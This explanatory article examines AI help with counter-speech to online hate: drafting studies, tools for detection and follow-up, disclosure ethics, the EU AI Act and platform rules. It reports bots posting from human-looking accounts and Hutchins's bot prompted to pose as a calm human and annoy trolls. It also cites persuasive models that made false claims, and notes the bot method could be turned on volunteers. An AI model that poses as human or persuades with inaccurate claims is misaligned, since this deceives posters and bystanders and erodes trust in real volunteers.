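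GPT-4o mini then wrote three replies to every message. One followed NGO guidelines and used the NGO texts. Another followed fact-checkers' guidelines and used the article. The third mixed the two sets of guidelines and used both kinds of source, so that it would correct the false claim, challenge the stereotype behind it and stay polite to the poster. The NGO operators and fact-checkers then revised the 324 drafts.

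They left 40% of the drafts unchanged. Both NGO operators and fact-checkers changed slightly fewer of the mixed drafts than of the drafts in their own style. They often cut the model's stock phrases. NGO operators kept deleting "important" and "recognize", while fact-checkers deleted "claim" and "false", because the model had exaggerated each profession's style.

Six volunteers compared the model's drafts with the professionals' edited versions for 78 heavily edited replies, and they usually preferred the edited versions. Of 99 judgements on each question, 68 favoured the edited version for following the guidelines, 64 for being precise and complete, and 63 for sounding natural. The volunteers preferred the model's draft about a third of the time.

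It is less clear that the drafts saved time. Revising one took eight minutes on average, the same time NGO operators needed to write a reply from scratch for CONAN in 2019. The comparison is a little unfair because Martone and colleagues also asked people to check each draft against its sources and mark the passages that supported it, but checking is the reason to involve a person. The researchers had also already matched each message with the right documents, which a working tool would have to find itself.

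37 online participants rated the edited replies from a bystander's point of view, on a five-point scale from "No attempt made" to "Very Good".

| Kind of reply | Corrects the facts | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages agreement | Promotes empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGO | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

A mixed reply to the refugee comment might explain who qualifies as a refugee and then acknowledge that high rents make people resentful. The mixed replies came first on three measures and a close second on the fourth. They were significantly better than the NGO replies at discouraging agreement. The paper's conclusion says they also beat the fact-checkers' replies, but the reported test doesn't compare those two.

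These ratings measure perceived effects, and raters agreed only modestly (kappa 0.25). Professionals had already edited the replies, so the ratings support using a model with an editor, not a bot that posts unedited replies from the same prompt.

### Help before and after the reply

Most research on AI counter-speech concentrates on writing, which is only one of the four phases the bidt report identifies: detecting hate, deciding whether to respond, writing, and dealing with what follows. The report came out of an early 2025 workshop of academics from several disciplines and practitioners from counter-speech groups and the tech industry, all of whom approved the text. It records their informed opinion rather than new experiments.

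For detection, the report suggests tools that flag hateful posts and point users to good replies already in the thread, which they could "like" if they don't want to write their own. That suits the #iamhere method, since likes move replies up the page. But such tools make the same mistakes as other classifiers, and a public flag can draw attention to the post it warns about.

To help people decide whether to reply, a tool could show how far a comment has spread or how aggressive the thread has become. It could also show replies that comforted someone, which might counter the widespread belief that replying is pointless. But people have to install such a tool or pay attention to its prompts, so it may mainly reach those who already reply. Obermaier and colleagues also note that such prompts shift responsibility from the platform to its users.

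For the writing phase, they propose that a model point out contradictions, patiently explain facts and help calm things down, while people express empathy and solidarity. This division fits what readers of Civilbot said, but it fits the Twitter experiments less well, because the replies that worked there mostly appealed to feelings.

If developers train a counter-speech model to persuade, someone will have to check that its claims are still accurate. In a series of experiments, almost 80,000 people discussed politics with language models. Overall, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate, but about a third of the most persuasive model's were wrong.

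Software may be able to help most, and with the least risk, in the last phase. After a volunteer replies to the refugee comment, a tool could hide abusive answers, save evidence of threats and prepare a report to the platform. Nobody has to pretend to be someone else, and a mistake usually means that the volunteer misses a comment rather than that a stranger is publicly accused. Unlike help with drafting, the tool would also address the fear of a hostile response that keeps the 31% silent.

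Obermaier and colleagues conclude that people should use AI to support their own judgement, and that fully automatic replies risk errors and a weaker sense of responsibility. That seems right, though part of their case is weaker than they suggest. They say replies on X provoked a backlash when people found them inauthentic or felt deceived, but Bär and colleagues, who studied those replies, never asked posters whether they had noticed the AI.

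### Should the account look like a person?

In most of the field experiments, posters saw replies from accounts that looked like ordinary people's. These accounts misled posters about who was behind them even when a researcher wrote the replies, and when a model wrote them, the accounts also misled posters about whether the writer was human.

Researchers have reasons for not telling people that a bot is replying to them and for not asking their consent. A "bot" label can change how people react, which makes the effect of the reply itself harder to measure. Some of Civilbot's readers, for example, dismissed kind words because a machine had produced them. Asking for consent first would make people more careful about what they post. The posts are also public, and people who insult a group in public can expect a stranger to reply with a two-sentence objection. Ethics boards sometimes allow research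 without consent when the risk is this small.

Fake accounts also deceive people other than the poster. Suppose an account called Karen writes "I'm glad they're here" under the refugee comment. A refugee reading the thread will wrongly conclude that at least one person in town is glad. With twenty such accounts, the charity would be faking local opinion, as troll farms do. One counter-speaker in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* made the same comparison and said that using bots would make them "no better".

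Fake accounts would also harm real volunteers. According to research cited in the bidt report, people who know X well are more likely to suspect that accounts they disagree with are bots. Each exposed fake gives a poster another excuse to ignore the next reply, even if a real person wrote it. Some of the people counter-speech is meant to help have also asked for honesty, as the Compass Centre activists did.

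The argument for secrecy in an experiment doesn't apply to a permanent service, because a charity that runs a bot every day isn't trying to find out what an unlabelled reply does. Nobody knows whether secrecy makes replies work better, because none of the field experiments sent the same reply from both a labelled and an unlabelled account.

*Counterspeakers' Perspectives* recommends that bots always disclose that they aren't human, but finds it less clear how much people should disclose when an AI assistant helps them write. Obermaier and colleagues also leave that question open. A sensible test is whether the person has read the words and stands behind them. A volunteer who checks a draft about asylum law and posts it unchanged is doing much the same as one who copies a sentence from a leaflet. But if the draft includes "My neighbours are refugees" and she has no such neighbours, posting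 it is a lie even if she labels it as AI-assisted.

### What the law and the platforms require

EU law makes a similar distinction. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A bot that argues with strangers from a human-looking account would probably break this rule.

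The same article requires organisations to disclose when AI generated a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A charity whose volunteers really check each draft could therefore probably post without a label. A factual reply about refugee status seems to fall within the rule, but a joke or a request to be kinder may not. The duty does not apply to individuals who use AI in a purely personal capacity.

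Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a way that other software can detect. That may help platforms, but someone reading a comment learns nothing from it.

The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but its separate exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A team that wanted to repeat the X experiment in Europe with an off-the-shelf model would need legal advice.

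Platforms also restrict automated replies. X has long barred them when the recipient hasn't asked for or clearly invited contact. Counter-speech bots reply to people who have done neither, so under a rule like that, only the platform or someone with its permission can run one. On Reddit, each forum's moderators can also ban bots. Having a person approve each reply may not satisfy such rules if software still sends it, whereas a volunteer who posts from her own account is much less likely to break them.

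### A bot that keeps harassers busy

Marcus Hutchins, the British security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, built a bot to keep internet trolls occupied. According to Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026), he objects to the usual advice to block trolls because they then move on to someone the abuse hurts more.

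When someone left a nasty comment under one of his posts, Hutchins looked through the commenter's history. If the commenter seemed to be a serial harasser, Hutchins put the account on a watchlist, and a language model on his own computer replied to its later comments. He told the model in its prompt that it was "a calm, confident human being" and should be as annoying as possible while keeping the troll engaged.

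Hutchins chose whom to answer based on each account's record rather than a single comment, and the machine did the rest. This avoids the worst problem with automatic replies. The person who wrote the refugee comment would not get a reply unless they had a long history of abuse.

Hutchins ran the bot for three days. One user reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it. Another argued with it under the post in which Hutchins revealed the trick, and kept going after he told them it was a bot. These stories come from a clip that Hutchins posted himself, and nobody measured whether the harassers spent less time on other targets as a result or just more time online.

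Even if this works, it is a poor template for counter-speech, because a reply meant to annoy the poster gives them no reason to reconsider. The prompt also has the model pose as human, which conflicts with the disclosure rules above if anyone offers the bot as a service in the EU.

The method would work just as well against counter-speakers. Someone could fill the watchlist with #iamhere members and have a model keep them busy all day with plausible questions about refugees, at almost no cost. Obermaier and colleagues expect worse abuses, including floods of comments and fake images aimed at people who speak up, coordinated false reports that get their accounts suspended, and authoritarian governments using hate speech detectors to find dissidents. Some participants in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* already cited suspicion that a poster was a bot as a reason for not replying.
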